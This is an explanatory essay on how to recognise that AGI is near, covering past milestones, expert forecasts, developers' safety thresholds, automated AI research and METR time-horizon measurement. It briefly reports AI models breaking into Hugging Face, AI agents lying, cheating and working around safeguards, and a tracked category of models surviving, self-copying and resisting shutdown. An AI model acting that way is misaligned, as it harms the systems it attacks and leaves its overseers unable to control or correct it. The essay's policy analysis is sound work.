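Gradual concern can also be too slow. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Researchers have much less time with AI. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants were so afraid of working without AI that they dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on. Grace admits that the normal process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

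### What became of the proposed signs

Chess had the most distinguished supporters as a milestone. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he had thought that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. This is almost exactly the reaction we would expect if Yudkowsky's premise is right.

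In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many people had thought such a victory was about ten years away, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs. Yudkowsky recalled that people had named Go as something they would see before the end, but he didn't say who. He thought AlphaGo's victory was better evidence about AI than the computer victory in chess, because AlphaGo relied on fairly general methods, and it lowered his opinion of the human brain. Still, he said that one would have to watch a thousand Earths to know whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI.

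Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "small". The machine has to work out what "it" refers to in each. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a better test of thinking than Turing's, since they seemed to require common sense. They were one of the two answers Yudkowsky got at the conference, where a panellist was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. The panellist was narrowly right, as language models reached about 90% in mid-2019. Two of the researchers who had developed the test with Levesque later co-wrote a paper on its defeat, which they took mainly to show how poorly such tests measure intelligence.

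François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to be hard to pass by practice alone. Each of its small visual puzzles has a new rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples. People find most of them easy, but language models did very badly on them for years. OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. His group has since issued harder versions.

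Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk to a person and a machine at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, passed as the human 73% of the time. By then hardly anyone still thought of passing the test as a sign of AGI.

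Yudkowsky was also wrong about what an AI's ability to converse would show. He wrote that some leading researchers would believe AGI was imminent once an AI seemed pretty smart to talk to, and that such an AI would already be an AGI. ChatGPT has seemed pretty smart to many millions of people since 2022, but few of them call the 2022 version an AGI.

By the time AI reached Olympiad gold in 2025, forecasters were at least assigning probabilities to milestones in advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of reaching gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. Google DeepMind's model scored 35 points out of 42, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the result as a forecast that came true. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and many people, including Todd, expected a larger gap between solving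 them and having new ideas.

### The open problems of 2026

That gap closed within about a year. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important unsolved problem in mathematics. The question's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. The same experts gave about a 10% chance by 2027 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

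On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. At least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Each took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

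Unlike Hofstadter with chess, mathematicians did not respond by saying that the problems had been easy all along. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their first impressions. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers), as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had taken an unusual trick from his work and used it in two problems that "could not be farther apart".

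OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or partly solved 372 (9%), so Yudkowsky's selection effect still applies, and some of the 372 were probably easier than they had looked. But they came from most areas of mathematics, and mathematicians are unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of hundreds of unrelated problems, including some of their favourites, by enough to explain the whole result.

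People argued instead about the consequences. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes a profession split between excitement and alarm over peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical uses for the results but thought anyone who harped on this didn't understand how mathematics progresses.

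Others accept the results but doubt how far they generalise. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training and testing AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

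This resembles the earlier reinterpretations, in which AI achieves a feat and someone explains why it was the wrong one. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that near the end, sceptics would point out that AI wasn't yet writing computer science papers. But Kapoor and colleagues have said what would count against their position, and they plan to rerun the test regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that position will be much harder to hold.

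### How near experts think AGI is

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a model that knows only the physics of 1911 has to come up with general relativity.

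On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, another of the company's founders, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Legg had settled on a date around 2028 by 2011 and has stayed close to it, unlike the researchers who kept predicting that AGI was about 40 years away.

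The LEAP experts expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026, their median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because the experts' date assumes that the panel will agree, the year by which the typical expert would give even odds of agreement is later, perhaps in the late 2050s.

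The disagreement is partly about definitions. For LEAP, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could easily meet Legg's definition and fail LEAP's. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of September and October. The panel has underestimated the pace of progress before, as have most forecasters. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

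Company leaders' forecasts of AI progress could reflect better information or a sales pitch. On most of the questions Todd checked, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have produced fairly accurate forecasts. This fits Yudkowsky's premise that the people with the best information see the furthest ahead.

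AI Forecast Ledger shows a worse record. Of the five high-profile predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad one had come true. The other four overestimated the pace of change, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger covers famous claims, which are probably more extreme than average, and five is a tiny sample. The failed predictions were also mostly about jobs and workplaces, whereas Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue. Leaders may be better at predicting what their models can do than how fast the world will put those abilities to use.

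Kapoor and colleagues would not be surprised by that. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society is transformed. For instance, AI may find new drugs much faster, but they will still have to go through years of clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet in this respect. Someone who holds this view could accept Hassabis's date and still not regard it as an emergency.

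This is a better objection to some fears than to others. Hospitals take years to adopt a new tool, but a hacker doesn't need anyone's approval to use one.

### How Yudkowsky's predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would be undeniable has held so far. Some people reject the concept of AI itself. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it groups protein folding, chess and text generators together largely for marketing. On that view, no feat could show that AGI is near.

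But the prediction was very easy to meet, since it would have come true even if 95% of researchers had been convinced. His related claim, that people would stay in the same state of knowledge, has held up less well. In 2019, the typical researcher expected human-level AI in 41 years. By 2023, that wait had fallen to 24 years, judging by that year's survey, which gave a date of 2047. As Grace argued, people can learn a lot from signs that remain open to dispute.

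The prediction that it would stay embarrassing to say AGI is near has mostly proved wrong. Yudkowsky expected the prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep mocking fears of extinction until the very end. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind says AGI is close and has founded an institute to think about what comes next. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was until recently chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and people in such positions were not saying this in public in 2017.

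Politicians have started to talk this way too. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit over safety fears in September 2026, and that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules.

Yudkowsky allowed that very soon before the end, the signs might become so obvious that people would find it acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. If Legg is right about 2028, this may be happening now, and people will have been embarrassed to say AGI was near for most of the time in which it mattered.

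Company leaders can also say that AGI is near more easily than most people can, because saying so helps attract investors. ICTA-UAB's *How do researchers feel about the potential impacts of AI on research?* (2026) notes that some people suspect the builders' warnings are a hype strategy. That suspicion is harder to apply to a survey described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), where more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

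Yudkowsky's third prediction, that people would not agree on what to do, looks right so far. Even the majority in that survey combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop. Irving wants a pause now. Kapoor and colleagues think making society more resilient is the most neglected defence and should become central, and they criticise those who focus on slowing AI down. Aaronson wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press the companies to pace their progress.

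Yudkowsky suggested a way to find out why someone hesitates to act. Someone who believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years can imagine that everyone else believes it too and agrees on the right policy. If they would feel much more comfortable carrying out the policy in that world, their hesitation isn't really about the date. By late 2026, a fair number of people have a date in mind but no shared policy.

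Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this ever changing. He thought institutions that could ignore a danger thirty years away were already making so many mistakes that they would mishandle an uncertain sign of one five years away. Cotra is more hopeful. The public has had some warning of superintelligence, having already seen thousands of examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Cotra thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards, because rapid progress in AI could bring about scientific agreement. Irving doubts that the most basic disagreements will be resolved before it is too late to change course, and so wants governments to act without waiting for a resolution.

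## Choosing milestones in advance

People mostly picked chess, Go and conversation as signs of AGI because these are impressive when humans do them. It might work better to ask which advances would make many others possible, and to decide what each would imply before anyone achieves it. Cremer and Whittlestone designed their canary method to identify the advances that matter most.

### From interviews to canaries

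The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about, such as human-level AI or large-scale election manipulation. The organisers then ask experts what currently prevents it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers for milestones on the path to human-level AI, because they aren't trained to identify them. It is better to ask them where the methods they use every day fall short, and to ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

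The experts then draw a causal graph in which each milestone is a node and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. They work in groups that mix disciplines, combine their graphs, and vote on disagreements that discussion can't settle. They can also turn the graph into a "fuzzy cognitive map" by giving each milestone a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), so that a change in one affects everything that depends on it.

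Finally, the experts choose as canaries the milestones with unusually many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. In the election example, campaign operatives might report that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, and the canary might be something as modest as sentiment analysis (detecting the mood of a text).

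Cremer and Whittlestone tried this out in a 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, of whom 14 worked in machine learning or AI-focused computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, animal cognition, philosophy and neuroscience. One question was what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, including grammar, common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception. A few may be the same thing under different names, since Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording.

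The 2020 paper named two canaries and the 2021 version added a third:

- Variable binding and disentanglement, which means representing something as separate parts that can be labelled and recombined, much as algebra uses *x*. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depended on this.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They expected it to lead to continual learning, among other things.
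- Positing unobservables, which means using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or somebody's intentions.

The two authors drew the causal graph without the experts and called the results preliminary. The trial therefore tested the interviews but only illustrated the other two steps.

### How the canaries have fared

AI can now do much of what mastering variable binding was supposed to make possible. Language models write grammatical sentences, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But nobody first announced that a machine had mastered variable binding. Developers trained larger networks with more computing power, and many of the 34 abilities improved together. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling.

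Perhaps the networks learned something like variable binding internally, in which case the graph was right but no one noticed the canary. Or perhaps they do mathematics without it, and the graph's arrow from variable binding to mathematics was wrong. It is hard to tell which, because no one turned the canary into a test that a system could pass or fail, so it gave no usable warning.

Flexible memory is harder to judge. AI agents can keep notes and consult them later, which is a kind of reusable memory but not obviously the continual learning the experts had in mind. Chatbots often discuss people's intentions, so they can posit unobservables, at least in text.

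With hindsight, the best canary may have been the discovery that larger networks kept getting better at almost everything. The list of 34 includes "scalability", but there it means learning to handle new things without disproportionately more data and computing power. The experts saw the need for ever more computing power as a limitation, but developers made a lot of progress by simply buying more.

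Cremer and Whittlestone anticipated several of these problems. They called their graph one of many possible mappings and warned that it will be less reliable for more abstract events. Machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A large and varied group should produce a more reliable graph but may never agree on one. The method also assumes that some time will pass between the canary and the event it warns of.

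Naming a canary could waste attention if it is wrong, or help developers decide what to work on next if it is right. Cremer and Whittlestone still prefer an imperfect graph to none, because the realistic alternative is guesswork by individual scholars. They would also rather watch a few false canaries than miss a real one. The method probably suits narrow dangers better than human-level AI, since people who run influence campaigns know what limits those campaigns, whereas nobody in 2020 knew what was holding back AGI.

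### What makes a good milestone

The failures described so far suggest six requirements:

- It comes early enough. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.
- AI is unlikely to reach it without the danger following. Chess failed this test badly.
- People can observe it. Variable binding failed, and so does any ability that a company keeps to itself.
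- It is hard to reach by a shortcut. GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute chats when it had instructions to play a character, which takes much less than general intelligence.
- People agree beforehand on what it means, as they had not done for Olympiad gold.
- It points to a particular response. ChatGPT alarmed many people but did not tell them what to do.

Some of these requirements conflict. Early milestones tend to produce more false alarms because more can happen between them and the danger. A milestone that is easy to observe may also be easy to reach by a shortcut. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, AI will tend to reach a measurable milestone before it has the broader ability that the milestone was meant to indicate.

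OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a different checklist to decide which dangers to track. There must be a plausible path from the AI's ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. People could not have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This is a sensible way to choose dangers, but it doesn't ensure early warning. For that, OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing risks, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

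### The thresholds that developers have set

In December 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, published a sketch of possible "tripwire capabilities" with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His candidates included helping a non-expert to make and release a chemical or biological weapon, helping a modestly funded state to make much worse ones, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, automating AI research, and making mass persuasion much cheaper. Developers' policies still include most of these, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through other measures, such as limits on political campaigning.

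A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical risks if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make known threats of either kind. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

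The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets similar thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It meets the higher one if it can replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need, which Anthropic describes as recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

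Both companies compare the model's help with what was available at a fixed date in the past. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's for specialists is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If developers instead compared each new model with the last one, the help available could grow enormously without any single model adding enough to reach the threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The Critical level requires more, for instance attacking many hardened systems unaided. The difference depends on words like "many" and "hardened", which turned out to be hard to apply.

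After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, outside experts disagreed about whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, even though OpenAI had published its definition well in advance. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported one view that reaching the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the break-in did not count, OpenAI had a lot to explain about how the threshold worked. Less than two months later, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

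Anthropic's policy has a threshold for sabotage but no separate one for hacking, although Anthropic did restrict access to its Mythos models because of what they could do to software. An AI system meets the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and sabotage by it could plausibly make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Meeting these conditions depends partly on how people use the model, so a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

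**Surviving and copying itself.** OpenAI defines this as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It is only a "research category" because OpenAI does not think anyone has yet worked out the threat well enough. If a model has this ability, OpenAI plans to turn the research category into a tracked one.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines several of them by expected harm, whereas OpenAI mostly describes what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than a list of capabilities, but it would be harder for an outsider to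 check.

All these definitions can change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. There may be good reasons for the revision, but a threshold is less useful as an advance agreement if the company can redefine it just as a model reaches it.

### Signals that are not dangerous abilities

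Computing power is the earliest signal available, since a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and lawmakers like it for this reason. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, relies on such thresholds, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* does not.

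A compute limit becomes outdated as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Anthropic uses the illustrative figure of training becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about an eightieth of the computing power (3⁴ = 81), which would put the new model well below the limit.

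Milestones could also measure general ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

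Developers can track perplexity continuously during training, but no particular value is obviously dangerous, and somebody would have to choose the thresholds. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

A third signal is the share of research that AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where one agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Before June, the ratio was below one. The change is striking, but the ratio measures activity, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent on a good one.

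Clymer and colleagues suggest a better test, which counts most research as automated when a developer would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The comparison is easy to picture, but no company is likely to run the experiment.

The following judgments are rough, and some of them could change quickly.

| Candidate | Early enough? | Does danger follow? | Observable? | Hard to shortcut? | Agreed beforehand? | Particular response? |
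|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes, if people act on partial automation | Disputed | Mostly from inside companies | Fairly, if judged by overall progress | Companies use different definitions | Much tighter security, perhaps a halt |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws unaided | Barely, as attackers could use it at once | Yes, as the ability spreads | Fairly well, despite disputes over the line | Yes, since an attack either works or fails | At OpenAI, but not everywhere | Restrict access and repair software |
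| Help with biological weapons | Probably, as the user still needs materials and time | Possibly, if someone tries | Poorly, as nobody can safely test the real thing | Not if tests only ask questions | Broadly | Restrict access and screen DNA orders |
| Surviving and copying itself | Unclear | Unclear | In test environments | Fairly | Hardly | Mostly further study |
| Computing power | Yes | Only loosely linked | Yes, for very large projects | No, because training gets more efficient | In some laws | Reporting and testing |
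| Share of research done by AI | Yes | Disputed | Only if companies publish it | No, if it counts hours | No | None yet |

No candidate does well on every criterion. Hacking comes closest, but it gives little time to prepare, a serious weakness in an alarm. The weaker signals may be most useful in combination. For example, a large increase in computing power could prompt officials to ask a developer how much of its research is done by AI, and a high share could prompt closer testing for dangerous abilities.

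### Automated AI research

Many people treat the automation of AI research as the decisive milestone because it could bring all the others closer. Anthropic says it set its own threshold for this partly because faster AI research alone could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

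Anthropic's threshold can also be met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Anthropic had to clarify the second condition after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. The two differ because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

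In Anthropic's illustration of doubled progress, developers normally train with three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which makes the yearly improvement ninefold. Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold improvement (9²). OpenAI's milestone of fivefold speed is a much larger change. On the same baseline, it would mean about a 59,000-fold improvement (9⁵) if it lasted a whole year.

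Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise had one level for models that substantially speed up AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Clymer and colleagues quote DeepMind's concern that this could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

In a paper written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues distinguish two thresholds. The first is the automation of most research. The second, which may be much higher, is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people. A model stolen at that point would be especially dangerous because it could keep improving after the theft. Governments could also miss rapid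 progress inside a company, since as of 2025 the American and British institutes tested models only before public release.

In a simple model, whether progress runs away depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose that AI does all the research, that AI twice as capable does it twice as fast, and that each doubling of capability takes *h* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *h*/2 times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up only if *h* is less than 2. If *h* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so some other limit would have to intervene. If *h* is 3, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third 27, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Nobody knows what *h* is. François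 Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, has long argued that self-improving systems run into diminishing returns, as science does despite its growing resources.

Bottlenecks are the other main reason for doubt. If AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the work at best doubles the speed, and a fivefold increase requires automating at least 80% of it. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a bigger constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Pachocki also says that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

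The evidence from inside OpenAI so far fits partial automation. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as its use of agents.

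Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "not inevitable" but possible sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Pachocki goes further and strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into self-improvement, which he thinks calls for "extreme caution". All three sources come from companies that would benefit from automating research, and Pachocki has seen internal results that outsiders haven't.

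The doubts are stronger objections to runaway progress than to the milestone. Suppose that some danger is three years away at the present pace. If AI doubles the speed of progress but accelerates it no further, the danger arrives in 18 months, less than the two years that Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need. Even people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion therefore have reason to want warning of such a speedup.

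The thresholds as written may not provide warning in time. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months", which it calls a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, AI will have made 15 months' progress at the 2024 pace before anyone can confirm the speed-up. Partial automation is a better trigger because it comes earlier, though developers will find it harder to agree on how much automation should trigger a response. Lehane wants governments to develop common measures of progress towards self-improvement. Until they do, each company chooses its own measures, and only its staff can see the results.

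## Measuring whether a milestone has been reached

The time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress that no AI company controls. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has published time horizons since March 2025.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes an initial set of 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a certain kind of program. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled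 professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it.

AI models then attempt the same tasks six times each, using software that lets them run commands on a computer. A program scores the results. Staff also review suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

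Finally, METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* is how sharply the probability of success, *p*, falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success is not reliable at one-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than for 50%, so this model's 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape, the 99% horizon would be about 17 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

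The figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

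The people METR times are also new to the work. When METR used problems from its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take about ten minutes for someone who knows the program well.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress was faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks,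 so it isn't strictly comparable with the one-hour figure.

Changing the tasks can change the answer considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured some of the same models. The table gives the results in minutes.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
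| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

When METR changed the questions in its test, older models mostly scored lower and newer ones higher, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of this change.

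Long tasks are the hardest to measure accurately. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but timing people on such tasks is expensive, since three people attempting one 27-hour task would need two full working weeks between them. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and part of the difficulty is that there are too few tasks that good models fail.

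*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis from outside METR, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%.

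Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed that easy stretch between about 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the rapid growth in those years but can't explain the growth since.

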